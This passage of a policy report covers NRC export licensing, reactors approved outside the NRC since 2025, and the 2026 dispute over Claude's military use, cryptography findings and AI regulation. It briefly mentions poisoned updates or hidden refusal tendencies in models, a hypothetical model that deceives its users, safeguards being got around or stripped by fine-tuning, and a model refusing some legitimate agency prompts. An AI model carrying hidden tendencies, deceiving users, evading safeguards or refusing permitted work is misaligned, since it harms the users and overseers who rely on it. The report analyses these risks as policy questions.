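Ahearne himself thought the NRC should not be making foreign policy. *Role of the NRC in export licensing*, an article in the Atomic Energy Law Journal, had already argued that the NRC should advise on exports but have no veto. Critics said that commissioners with no expertise in nuclear weapons should not decide what endangered the common defense, and that foreign customers would turn to more reliable sellers. They thought that if anyone was to check the president on such questions, it should be Congress.

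The NRC did not use its main expertise in these decisions. In March 1981 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's licence to export a Westinghouse reactor to the Philippines, although the agency had refused to examine the health and safety risks there, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981).

After the Three Mile Island accident, critics also called exports a distraction. The commissioners had voted on the 1979 Tarapur shipment five days before the accident, and Ahearne had written a thirty-page opinion on it. Kemeny's commission wanted the NRC to give up duties that had nothing to do with safety. In January 1980 a second inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, proposed moving export licensing to the State Department or the arms control agency. In February three of the five NRC commissioners asked the White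 House to take export licensing away from the agency. The other two replied that the NRC had had enough time for safety but had been too relaxed about it. Carter's reorganization plan left export licensing with the NRC.

GAO thought the distraction was small. The main export office had twelve professional staff, out of about 3,300 positions at the NRC, and none of the twelve worked on reactor safety. The commissioners were also delegating more, personally reviewing 36 percent of major export licences in the Act's third year, down from 60 percent in its first. This evidence is stronger against the complaint about staff than the complaint about commissioners, since a case like Tarapur could still take up a great deal of the commissioners' time.

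GAO considered several replacements. Congress could create a small independent export agency or give the job to a self-governing part of another regulator. It could also give licensing to the executive branch and review the largest sales itself, as it already did with arms exports. GAO found no strong enough reason to recommend a change, but said Congress could legitimately reopen the choice.

The critics were right that the NRC was an odd choice to license exports, but their argument supports moving the job to another independent body as much as moving it to the State Department. Tarapur showed the value of having a body outside the administration apply the law, and applying it did not require knowledge of reactor safety. The 1978 Act also let the president overrule the NRC when he thought diplomacy mattered more.

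### The division of work today

The agencies still divide the work much as they did in 1978. The NRC's compilation of nuclear law still includes the Act's export sections and a later section on consulting the Defense Department about certain exports. The NNSA, which also runs the weapons program, now reviews requests to share nuclear technology before the energy secretary decides on them. In 2015 DOE replaced its broad permission for non-communist countries with a list of countries that qualify, which narrowed the gap GAO had complained about. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the State Department to pursue at least twenty new nuclear cooperation agreements.

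The checks that Carter faced in 1980 are weaker now. He had always doubted that Congress could overturn his decision by a vote he could not veto, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against such votes in an immigration case. To stop a presidential override today, Congress would probably have to pass an ordinary law, and would need a two-thirds majority in both houses if the president vetoed it.

The NRC has also lost some of its independence. An executive order of February 2025 requires independent agencies to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. As written, the order would bar the commissioners from rejecting an administration's reading of a deadline, as they did over Tarapur.

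## Reactors approved without the NRC since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. Three of them either let other agencies approve new reactors without the NRC or changed how the NRC makes its own decisions. He relied on the exemptions Congress had left for research reactors, DOE contractors and the military, and applied them to private companies that hope to sell reactors. He did not ask Congress to amend the 1974 Act.

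### The orders of May 2025

Section 202 of the 1974 Act requires an NRC licence for commercial demonstration reactors. In Order 14301, published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), Trump formally found that advanced reactors built under DOE and "not to produce commercial electric power" would be for research. On that reading, DOE can approve them itself, without an NRC licence. Trump also told the department to start a pilot program outside the national laboratories and approve at least three reactors, with the goal of all three reaching criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026.

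Under the same order, the energy secretary assigns each applicant a team to help speed up its application. The team includes officials from every part of DOE with authority to "oppose, or approve the application", and each member reports directly to the secretary. Even the AEC, after 1961, had separate staff for reviewing and developing reactors.

Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), gives the Army until September 30, 2028, to start a reactor at a domestic base, which the Army itself will regulate. DOE must use every legal authority it has to approve privately funded reactors on its sites, where they would power AI data centers or meet other national security needs. The first should be running within 30 months, by late November 2027. DOE must also begin designating AI data centers at its sites as "critical defense facilities"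 where appropriate. The designation gives DOE a reason to treat a private reactor that powers a data center as defense work, even though it looks much like a commercial plant.

Order 14300 deals with the NRC. In the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), Trump compared the 133 completed reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorized since then that have entered commercial operation. He blamed the NRC for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the cost of doing without nuclear power. He also objected that it charges applicants by the hour, so a slow review brings in more money. The NRC had 18 months to rewrite its regulations, and had to:

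- decide on any new reactor within 18 months, with a cap on its hourly fees to enforce the deadline
- reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk
- cut staff, although some offices, such as new reactor licensing, could grow
- shrink its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law allows
- create a faster route for designs that DOE or the Defense Department had already tested

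### One reactor through the pilot program

Valar Atomics, a start-up in El Segundo, California, was one of ten companies that DOE picked for the pilot program in August 2025. That spring it had joined Texas, Utah and others in a lawsuit arguing that very small reactors should not need NRC licences. The Air Force flew Valar's helium-cooled reactor, the Ward 250, to Utah, where the company installed it at the Utah San Rafael Energy Lab, a state research site.

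Valar needed no NRC licence because DOE treats the reactor as research under its own control. Whether it is research and whether it is under DOE's control are both open to argument. The contractor exemption covers work done on DOE's behalf, but companies in the pilot program pay for their own reactors and hope to profit from the designs. As for research, Valar's founder, Isaiah Taylor, said in a DOE announcement that "this reactor was built to make power". DOE has called another of the new reactors a "demonstration reactor", the term used in section 202.

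DOE can argue that a test without electricity sales shows whether a design works, not whether it suits the market, and that a company's later plans do not change the test's purpose. This argument is reasonable for a first experiment, but less so the more a test reactor resembles the product. The courts accepted what ERDA said about its waste tanks because the clause on waste refers to an "express purpose". The clause on demonstration reactors uses only the word "purpose", so a judge might examine the evidence more closely.

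DOE officials judge the reactor's safety. Under the department's nuclear safety rules, the operator analyzes possible accidents and proposes ways to prevent them. DOE approves the analysis, then checks before startup that the plant and crew are ready. NRC guidance signed in December 2025 lets NRC staff observe these reviews, ask questions and submit input, according to E&E News' *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*. NRC staff have no vote, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no role because the reactor is not a defense facility.

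The public can learn much less about a reactor DOE approves than about one the NRC licenses. The NRC puts applications on a public docket and lets neighbors ask for a hearing, but DOE holds no licensing hearings. In January 2026, NPR reported that DOE had rewritten more than a dozen internal safety and security orders for the program, cutting hundreds of pages, and had shown them to the companies but not to the public. In February, DOE adopted an exclusion that lets it skip environmental studies for many advanced reactors.

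DOE announced on June 18, 2026, that the Ward 250 had gone critical. Taylor said the site had been empty nine months earlier. The reactor met the July 4 target, but Nuclear News' *Valar’s Ward 250 reaches criticality in Utah* (2026) quotes DOE as calling this a "zero-power" demonstration, in which a reactor sustains a chain reaction but produces almost no heat. Taylor told the Deseret News (2026) that the next goal was to make power before July 4, which the executive order had not required. On July 1, Valar and the chipmaker Nvidia announced that they would explore building AI data centers in Utah, according to KSL's *New partnership touts nuclear-powered AI with minimal water use* (2026).

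Four reactors met the deadline, and a fifth followed in August:

| Reactor | Company | Site | Criticality in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | June 4 |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | State energy laboratory, Utah | Announced June 18 |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | June 30 |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | By July 4 |
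| Groves | Oklo | Company site in Lockhart, Texas | August 5 |

The Department of Energy (DOE) counted Trump's target as met when Unity went critical, and its announcement, *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026), credits "President Trump's precedent-setting directive". But Trump had asked for three reactors outside the national laboratories, and by July 4 there was only one. Unity also belonged to a separate DOE initiative, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. Location matters legally too, because DOE's claim to control a reactor is easier to accept inside its own laboratory than on a company's land in Texas, where Oklo built Groves.

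### The Army's Janus program

The Army announced its program, Janus, in October 2025 and named nine candidate bases the next month. Private companies will own and run small reactors there, and the Army will pay them as they reach agreed milestones. The program relies on the older exemption for reactors that the president authorizes for military purposes, so the companies do not need to argue that they are doing research.

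The Army will review the reactors' safety itself. Order 14299 also put the secretary of the Army in charge of nuclear energy for bases and operations across the Defense Department, so he is responsible both for getting reactors built and for regulating them. Naval Reactors also does both jobs, but the Army has not run a power reactor since the 1970s. The Air Force chose an NRC licence at Eielson, which suggests that a military customer can accept an outside regulator.

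Janus has until September 30, 2028, to start its first reactor and has no operating record yet. But it may affect civilian plants too. Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that a company could use data from a reactor on a base to speed up NRC licensing of the same design. (DOW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

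### Citing an earlier approval

Anyone who wants to sell electricity to the public still needs an NRC licence. On April 2, 2026, the NRC proposed letting applicants support their case with an earlier DOE or Defense Department approval. It announced the final rule on October 22, after receiving 136 comment submissions, and the rule takes effect 30 days after publication, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026).

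The rule gives companies a third way to prove that a new kind of safety feature works. Until now, a company could rely on a combination of analysis, tests and experience, or it could test a prototype. Now it can also cite an approval by DOE or the Defense Department. It must explain how that approval satisfies the NRC's regulations and address any change in the design, the site, the hazards or the assumptions behind the safety case.

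Together with the NRC's other recent changes, the rule gives a company the following route to market:

1. The company builds a test reactor under DOE or on a military base, and that department approves its safety.
2. The reactor runs. Order 14300 asks for designs that have "demonstrated the ability to function safely" but does not say at what power or for how long.
3. The company applies to the NRC for a commercial version, cites the earlier approval and explains the differences.
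4. NRC staff review the application. Their draft guidance told them to "leverage" the earlier approval in ten areas, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance*. The final guidance took effect on November 23, 2026, and applicants may choose whether to use it, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).
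5. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concentrates on "truly novel or noteworthy" technology and other significant safety issues, under a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A company could argue that a design DOE has already run is no longer novel.
6. If opponents win a hearing, it starts before the staff finish their technical review. Most should end in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Opponents may therefore have to argue without the staff's finished analysis.

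The rule changes what evidence the NRC will accept for these reactors, but applicants must still meet every NRC requirement. When the NRC proposed the rule, Jeremy Bowen, head of its advanced reactor office, said of DOE's and the Defense Department's work that "we're going to build on that work, not repeat it" (NRC). The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, and its allies object that the NRC is "changing the safety standard" (NIRS (2026)). The rule's wording does not support this objection, though the change in accepted evidence could matter just as much as a change in the standard.

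If DOE has measured how hot the fuel gets in a real reactor, the NRC gains little by requiring the same experiment again. Relying on DOE's judgment that the temperature was acceptable is different, because DOE made that judgment under its own rules and while trying to meet a deadline. The final rule allows an applicant to cite both the measurement and the judgment. Order 14300 goes further and directs the NRC not to revisit risks that the other departments have "already addressed". The NRC says it will still evaluate safety independently, but how far it does so will depend on how much of the underlying analysis its reviewers ask to see.

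### Who controls the NRC

The NRC now has less protection from the president. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them, as cabinet departments had long done. The NRC's final rule on earlier approvals lists this order among those the agency had to address. The White House can therefore review the NRC's rules on how far to trust DOE, a department the president also runs.

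On June 13, 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Hanson said Trump had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

The Supreme Court has since made it very hard for a dismissed commissioner to win in court. On June 29, 2026, it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal at will. The majority overruled a 1935 precedent that had supported such protections across the government. The decision covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes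 that similar protections elsewhere are on "precarious legal footing". The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's mandates against private parties, and so must answer to the president. The NRC does this when it writes rules for utilities or fines them. On the same day, the Court upheld the protections of Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history, but the NRC has no similar history.

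One argument for this result is that voters can punish a president for a bad energy policy but cannot vote out a commissioner. Presidents had always nominated the commissioners and chosen the chairman, so the NRC was never entirely outside politics. The Senate must still confirm new members, and the NRC still needs three commissioners for a quorum. Congress could also require a supermajority for some votes, an option the Congressional Research Service lists.

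Still, the ruling weakens the protection that Congress gave the regulator when it took licensing away from the AEC. The NRC remains separate from DOE, but the president sets DOE's deadlines for new reactors and can probably dismiss a commissioner who doubts what DOE approved. This pressure would be hard to see from outside, because the law has not changed and a commissioner who expected to be fired for voting no might vote yes.

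The layoffs that Order 14300 requires will also leave the NRC with fewer people for some of its work. A reviewer with less time has more reason to accept DOE's analysis. The fee caps add another reason, since a difficult application could cost the NRC more than it is allowed to charge.

### Delay under the NRC

The case against the NRC is serious. *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that reviews of new reactors could take five years. NuScale, a company with a small reactor design, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application. The NRC took from 2017 to January 2023 to review and certify the design. A start-up can run out of money in that time before learning whether its reactor works.

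Taylor argues that engineers cannot design a perfect reactor on paper and have to learn by building. The AEC's mock-up tests of emergency cooling support his argument. A regulator that makes it very hard to build test reactors loses the evidence those reactors would provide. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), of the clean-energy advocacy group ClearPath, call programs like DOE's "the fastest way to move from design to demonstration".

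But Trump's count of two reactors since 1978 overstates the NRC's part in the shortage. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed fourteen new reactors, and power companies finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. The companies gave up on the other twelve mainly because natural gas was cheap and construction was expensive, although meeting NRC rules was part of that expense.

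The NRC has also become faster. In May 2025 the Tennessee Valley Authority applied to build a 300-megawatt reactor at Oak Ridge, on the site once meant for the Clinch River breeder. It had its construction permit by late October 2026, about seventeen months later and within the new 18-month limit. TVA did not need a DOE test reactor first, though it will still need a licence to operate. The reactor is a familiar boiling-water type, so the NRC may take longer over something like the Ward 250. Even so, the permit is evidence that Congress and the president could speed up the regulator without bypassing it.

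### The evidence on speed and safety

The first reactor in DOE's program went critical just over a year after Trump signed the order in May 2025. Comparing that year with a five-year NRC review is misleading, because the NRC was judging full-size plants that would run for decades, while DOE was approving small reactors for a first test at almost no power. The Department of Energy (2026) expected the Mark-0 test to lead to electricity from later reactors only in 2027 and beyond. Neither the program's speed nor its early tests show what that electricity will cost utilities.

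There is hardly any evidence on safety. DOE said that the Mark-0 test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely", which is more than a zero-power test can establish. Such a test shows that the engineers calculated the chain reaction correctly and that the operators can start and stop it. It produces little radioactive material and puts almost no strain on the cooling system, so it reveals little about the heat the fuel gives off after shutdown, which melted the core at Three Mile Island.

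The new reactors are small, so even a bad accident would release much less radioactive material than one at a large power station. That makes DOE's approval of a first experiment in the Idaho desert easy to defend. But it is a much weaker basis for licensing dozens of commercial copies that would run at full power near towns and data centers. For those, the NRC would need months of operating records from a test reactor, including its faults, and enough independence to refuse a license if the records were poor.

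## One AI model in civilian and military use: can a line be drawn?

Nuclear law regulates things an inspector can find, such as a reactor, a waste tank or a kilogram of uranium. A frontier AI model is a computer file containing billions of numbers, called *weights*, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic, has served the public and the military at the same time, and in 2026 a dispute over its military use reached the courts.

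### From the public website to classified networks

Companies and the public use Anthropic's Claude to write, program and answer questions. American intelligence and defense agencies have used it since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the government. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work that Anthropic supplied through partner companies. In March 2026 the military was using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). According to Scientific American, Claude summarized information for the military but could not fire a weapon.

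Anthropic restrains the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values and intentions, running software that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has looser restraints. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene. The usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

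The two versions did not cleanly separate civilian customers from military ones. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial model. The model refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. That August Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. Defense contractors used Claude to build some of the products they sold to the government.

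### The dispute with the Pentagon

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but still refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

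Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. Anthropic also believed that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, agencies can lawfully buy many kinds of data about Americans, and a model can easily combine them into a profile of each person.

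The department replied that the government, not a supplier, decides how the military operates within the law. A senior official told Axios that it was often unclear what the two limits covered (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The official said the military could not negotiate each use with a company or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, later told the court that Anthropic had wanted the military to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception.

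On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the 1950 law would have implied that it was indispensable.

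Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside defense. The next day the NRC turned down a request to authorize a Claude model, and soon afterward the NNSA told its teams to pause work that used one. Congress had put nuclear regulation and nuclear weapons in separate agencies in 1974, but one order about the same model affected both.

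Hegseth applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, the government first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that it could not, because the military's copy does not change after delivery and Anthropic cannot reach it. An update has to replace the whole model, and the department and cloud companies test the new one first. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

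On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She threw out the designation and barred the government from enforcing the wider ban, but left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere.

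The federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on the second law, sided with the Pentagon 2–1 on September 25, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work that the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

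On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In a supporting brief, seventeen former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", DefenseScoop reported (Vincent, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

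The appeals court's worry about updates is legitimate. Nobody can yet read a model's weights and rule out a hidden tendency to refuse certain orders, and tests cover only the situations testers think of. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. But these concerns apply to every company that sells models to the military, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. The concerns are at least as strong a reason to have several suppliers as to exclude one.

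The Pentagon now has several AI models. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Michael said in September that about 90 percent of its classified work had moved from Claude to models from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic. The department had stopped using Claude by October 5, later than planned because so many of its systems contained it, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. An official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that they paid for Claude themselves and did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems.

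Nobody outside the military decides whether a model is reliable enough to control a weapon. The Defense Department enforces its own directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, much as DOE enforces the safety rules for warhead plants. Anthropic tried to add an outside limit by contract, but this was a weak substitute for regulation because the company could not check compliance and the military could switch suppliers.

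### Finding flaws in software

In April 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. To find a flaw, a model reads a program's code, looks for inputs the programmer did not expect, and tries them. A defender can then repair the flaw, or an attacker can use it to break in before it is fixed. The search is the same for both, so a developer cannot easily train a model to do it only for defenders.

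Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to selected technology companies and to organizations responsible for critical software, but not to the public. It also briefed the government. News reports that month said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government networks and breaks into foreign ones, had begun using the model. By June the agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's products were a risk to national security.

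### Breaking codes

Cryptography research also has both civilian and military uses. In July 2026 Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model worked for 60 hours and that the effort cost about $100,000. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers could simply withdraw it.

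On November 30 Anthropic published four more papers, based on the work of an internal Claude model. They concern lattice cryptography, which protects messages with problems about high-dimensional grids that should be hard to solve even for quantum computers. One paper describes a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the current US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards.

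Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses in cryptography currently in use. They reported these to the government but did not publish them. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On December 5 the companies replied in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

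A good argument for delay is that replacing a cipher in banks, phones and government systems takes years, while a software company can often repair a flaw in days. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay in one country or a few companies.

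The NSA is also an awkward choice to oversee this research, because it advises the government on which codes are safe but can read foreign messages more easily if a weakness stays secret. The AEC had a similar conflict between protecting the public and carrying out its own program. As reported, though, the NSA only made a request. Around 1980 it wanted legal power to review cryptography papers before publication, but it got only a voluntary arrangement with researchers.

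### What the nuclear questions say about a model

Four facts helped sort the government's nuclear facilities: the owner, the customer, the purpose and the material.

| Question | Nuclear facilities | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Usually the government, on both sides of the line | Anthropic develops both versions, but the military controls its own copies |
| Who is the customer? | The best guide to who needs a licence | Clear for one copy, but not for the model |
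| What is it for? | Decides many cases, depending on who states the purpose | Can change with every request |
| What is the material? | Inspectors can weigh it and measure its enrichment | No measurement separates civilian weights from military ones |

Ownership was a poor guide to which nuclear facilities needed a licence, and it is no better a guide for Claude. DOE's contractors are exempt from licensing for work they do for the government's account. A company that develops a model to sell to everyone is working for its own account, even if it later delivers a version to the Pentagon.

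The customer still shows whether a particular copy of a model is in civilian or military use. A copy on a classified network has a military customer, and the public website does not. But the model itself doesn't have to be divided between customers as enriched uranium was. Each kilogram from the enrichment plants went to either utilities or bomb-makers, while Anthropic can sell the same model to a hospital and a spy agency without making more of it.

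Purpose is the hardest of the four to apply. A warhead core is easy to tell from reactor fuel, but a request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether the person asking maintains the program or wants to attack it. Anthropic tried to define forbidden purposes with its two limits, and the Pentagon complained that they were vague. Applying even a clear definition would have depended on the military's account of what it was doing, much as the courts relied on ERDA's account of its waste tanks.

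The nuclear and AI cases differ most in the material to be controlled. In 1979, an inventory at Erwin revealed that uranium was missing. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing. Copying costs almost nothing, and the owner cannot get every copy back.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue against the nuclear analogy for AI in *AI and the A-bomb*. They write that no separate capability or "mode" divides peaceful AI systems from harmful ones, whereas a country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium. They add that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two, so a government cannot control AI by controlling its own laboratories.

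Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap more than some accounts suggest. France separates plutonium to make fuel for power stations, though these accounts say that separation has no peaceful purpose. Enriching uranium for power stations also takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. Still, a country that wants a bomb has to enrich its uranium further, which gives inspectors a chance to notice. Someone with a capable AI model may only have to ask it a different question to move from civilian to military use.

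Private companies' lead in AI also reverses the bargaining position of 1946, when the government had a monopoly. In 2026 the Pentagon had to ask for unrestricted use of Claude. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic partly because, as he told the company, he had other suppliers. The Cairo Review argues that once the military depends on frontier models, the government will demand guaranteed access and the power to override the developer. It predicts that companies will stay private but operate increasingly like defense contractors.

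### Lines that might still work

A regulator may still be able to draw a line even though the nuclear questions fail. It could classify copies, places or information, rather than classifying a whole model as civilian or military.

The most practical line is between the civilian and military deployments. Claude Gov ran on government systems that Anthropic could not see into, so a civilian regulator could oversee the public service without reading military secrets. Each update replaces the whole model, so officials could also check each new version when it is delivered. This line would work fairly well for rules about use, such as who may see the prompts and who must report an accident, but not for a fault from training that both versions share. If Claude had a hidden tendency to deceive its users, for example, a civilian regulator might find it in the public version while the military copy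 kept running.

If military versions of a model have to be *fine-tuned*, meaning that the developer gives a finished model a smaller amount of extra training, then fine-tuning could mark the line between civilian and military versions. Fine-tuning leaves records, and a contract can require the developer to keep them. But Klyman and Piliero point out that fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards easily and cheaply, and much of the difference between a public and a restricted version may lie in those safeguards rather than in the model's abilities. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 is a public version of its restricted Mythos 5. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5 because it believed that somebody had found a way around the safeguards. So this line would work if the company and the customer both follow the rules, but it would not stop someone who stole the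 model.

A secure data center is the closest AI equivalent of a guarded nuclear plant. A developer can keep its weights in a few buildings, limit how much data leaves them and record who runs the model. This would make theft harder and give inspectors specific sites to visit. It would not separate civilian from military use, because customers anywhere can send requests to the model. It also would not stop other companies from publishing similar weights. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Guarding a model therefore protects a short lead if it is already on sale and a longer one if it is unreleased.

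A data center's legal status can also change even if its use does not. Under Trump's 2025 order, DOE can designate AI data centers at its sites as "critical defense facilities." If defense facilities were exempt from regulation, a developer could avoid it by moving onto federal land, even if most of its customers were civilians.

Computing thresholds resemble the five-kilogram threshold for guarding bomb-grade uranium. Klyman and Piliero see chips as the one part of AI that governments can control, since training an advanced model takes a great many of them and few countries can make them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays much the same, while developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer,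 wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 calculations, including some that advanced the frontier.

A regulator could still use a threshold to decide which developers to watch, if officials lowered it regularly and also tested what the models could do. But the threshold would not show whether a model was for civilian or military use, and it leaves out computing used after training, which the attack on HAWK required.

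### Secrecy rules that may already apply

The Atomic Energy Act may already restrict some of what AI models write. Restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this can include a model's output. If Claude worked out an important secret of warhead design from public physics papers, the answer could be restricted data even though no government scientist had contributed to it.

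One precedent is a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had published together before, and a federal judge temporarily blocked it. AI models are also good at combining scattered information.

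Zhang and Henderson think a model's weights might be restricted data if a company publishes them and users can extract weapons secrets from them. If the company keeps the weights and filters the model's answers, they think perhaps only an answer that contains a secret would be restricted data. The energy secretary or the NRC could subpoena a developer to find out what its model reveals.

The claim that a developer would very probably be liable for such an answer is too strong. The judge in the *Progressive* case issued only a preliminary order, which does not bind other courts. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The Act's criminal penalties also require an intent to harm the United States, or reason to believe that somebody will use the data to do so. A developer that tested its model carefully and blocked dangerous answers would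 have a reasonable defense, although its published warnings about nuclear risks could count against it.

Even if the theory is right, it covers only nuclear information. No similar rule classifies a software flaw or a new attack on a cipher as soon as it is discovered. Extending the rule to them would do a lot of harm, because the people who most need to know about a flaw are usually the private engineers who have to fix it. Zhang and Henderson themselves wonder whether governments should focus on later steps toward a weapon, rather than on secrecy, once ordinary people have models that can reconstruct secret information.

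For nuclear secrets, the rule also leaves developers dependent on the weapons program. A company cannot reliably test for restricted data without someone cleared to know what that data is. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the NNSA, the agency that designs nuclear warheads, to build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones. A civilian AI regulator would need the same kind of help from the NNSA.

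## The June 2026 executive order: security agencies reviewing commercial AI

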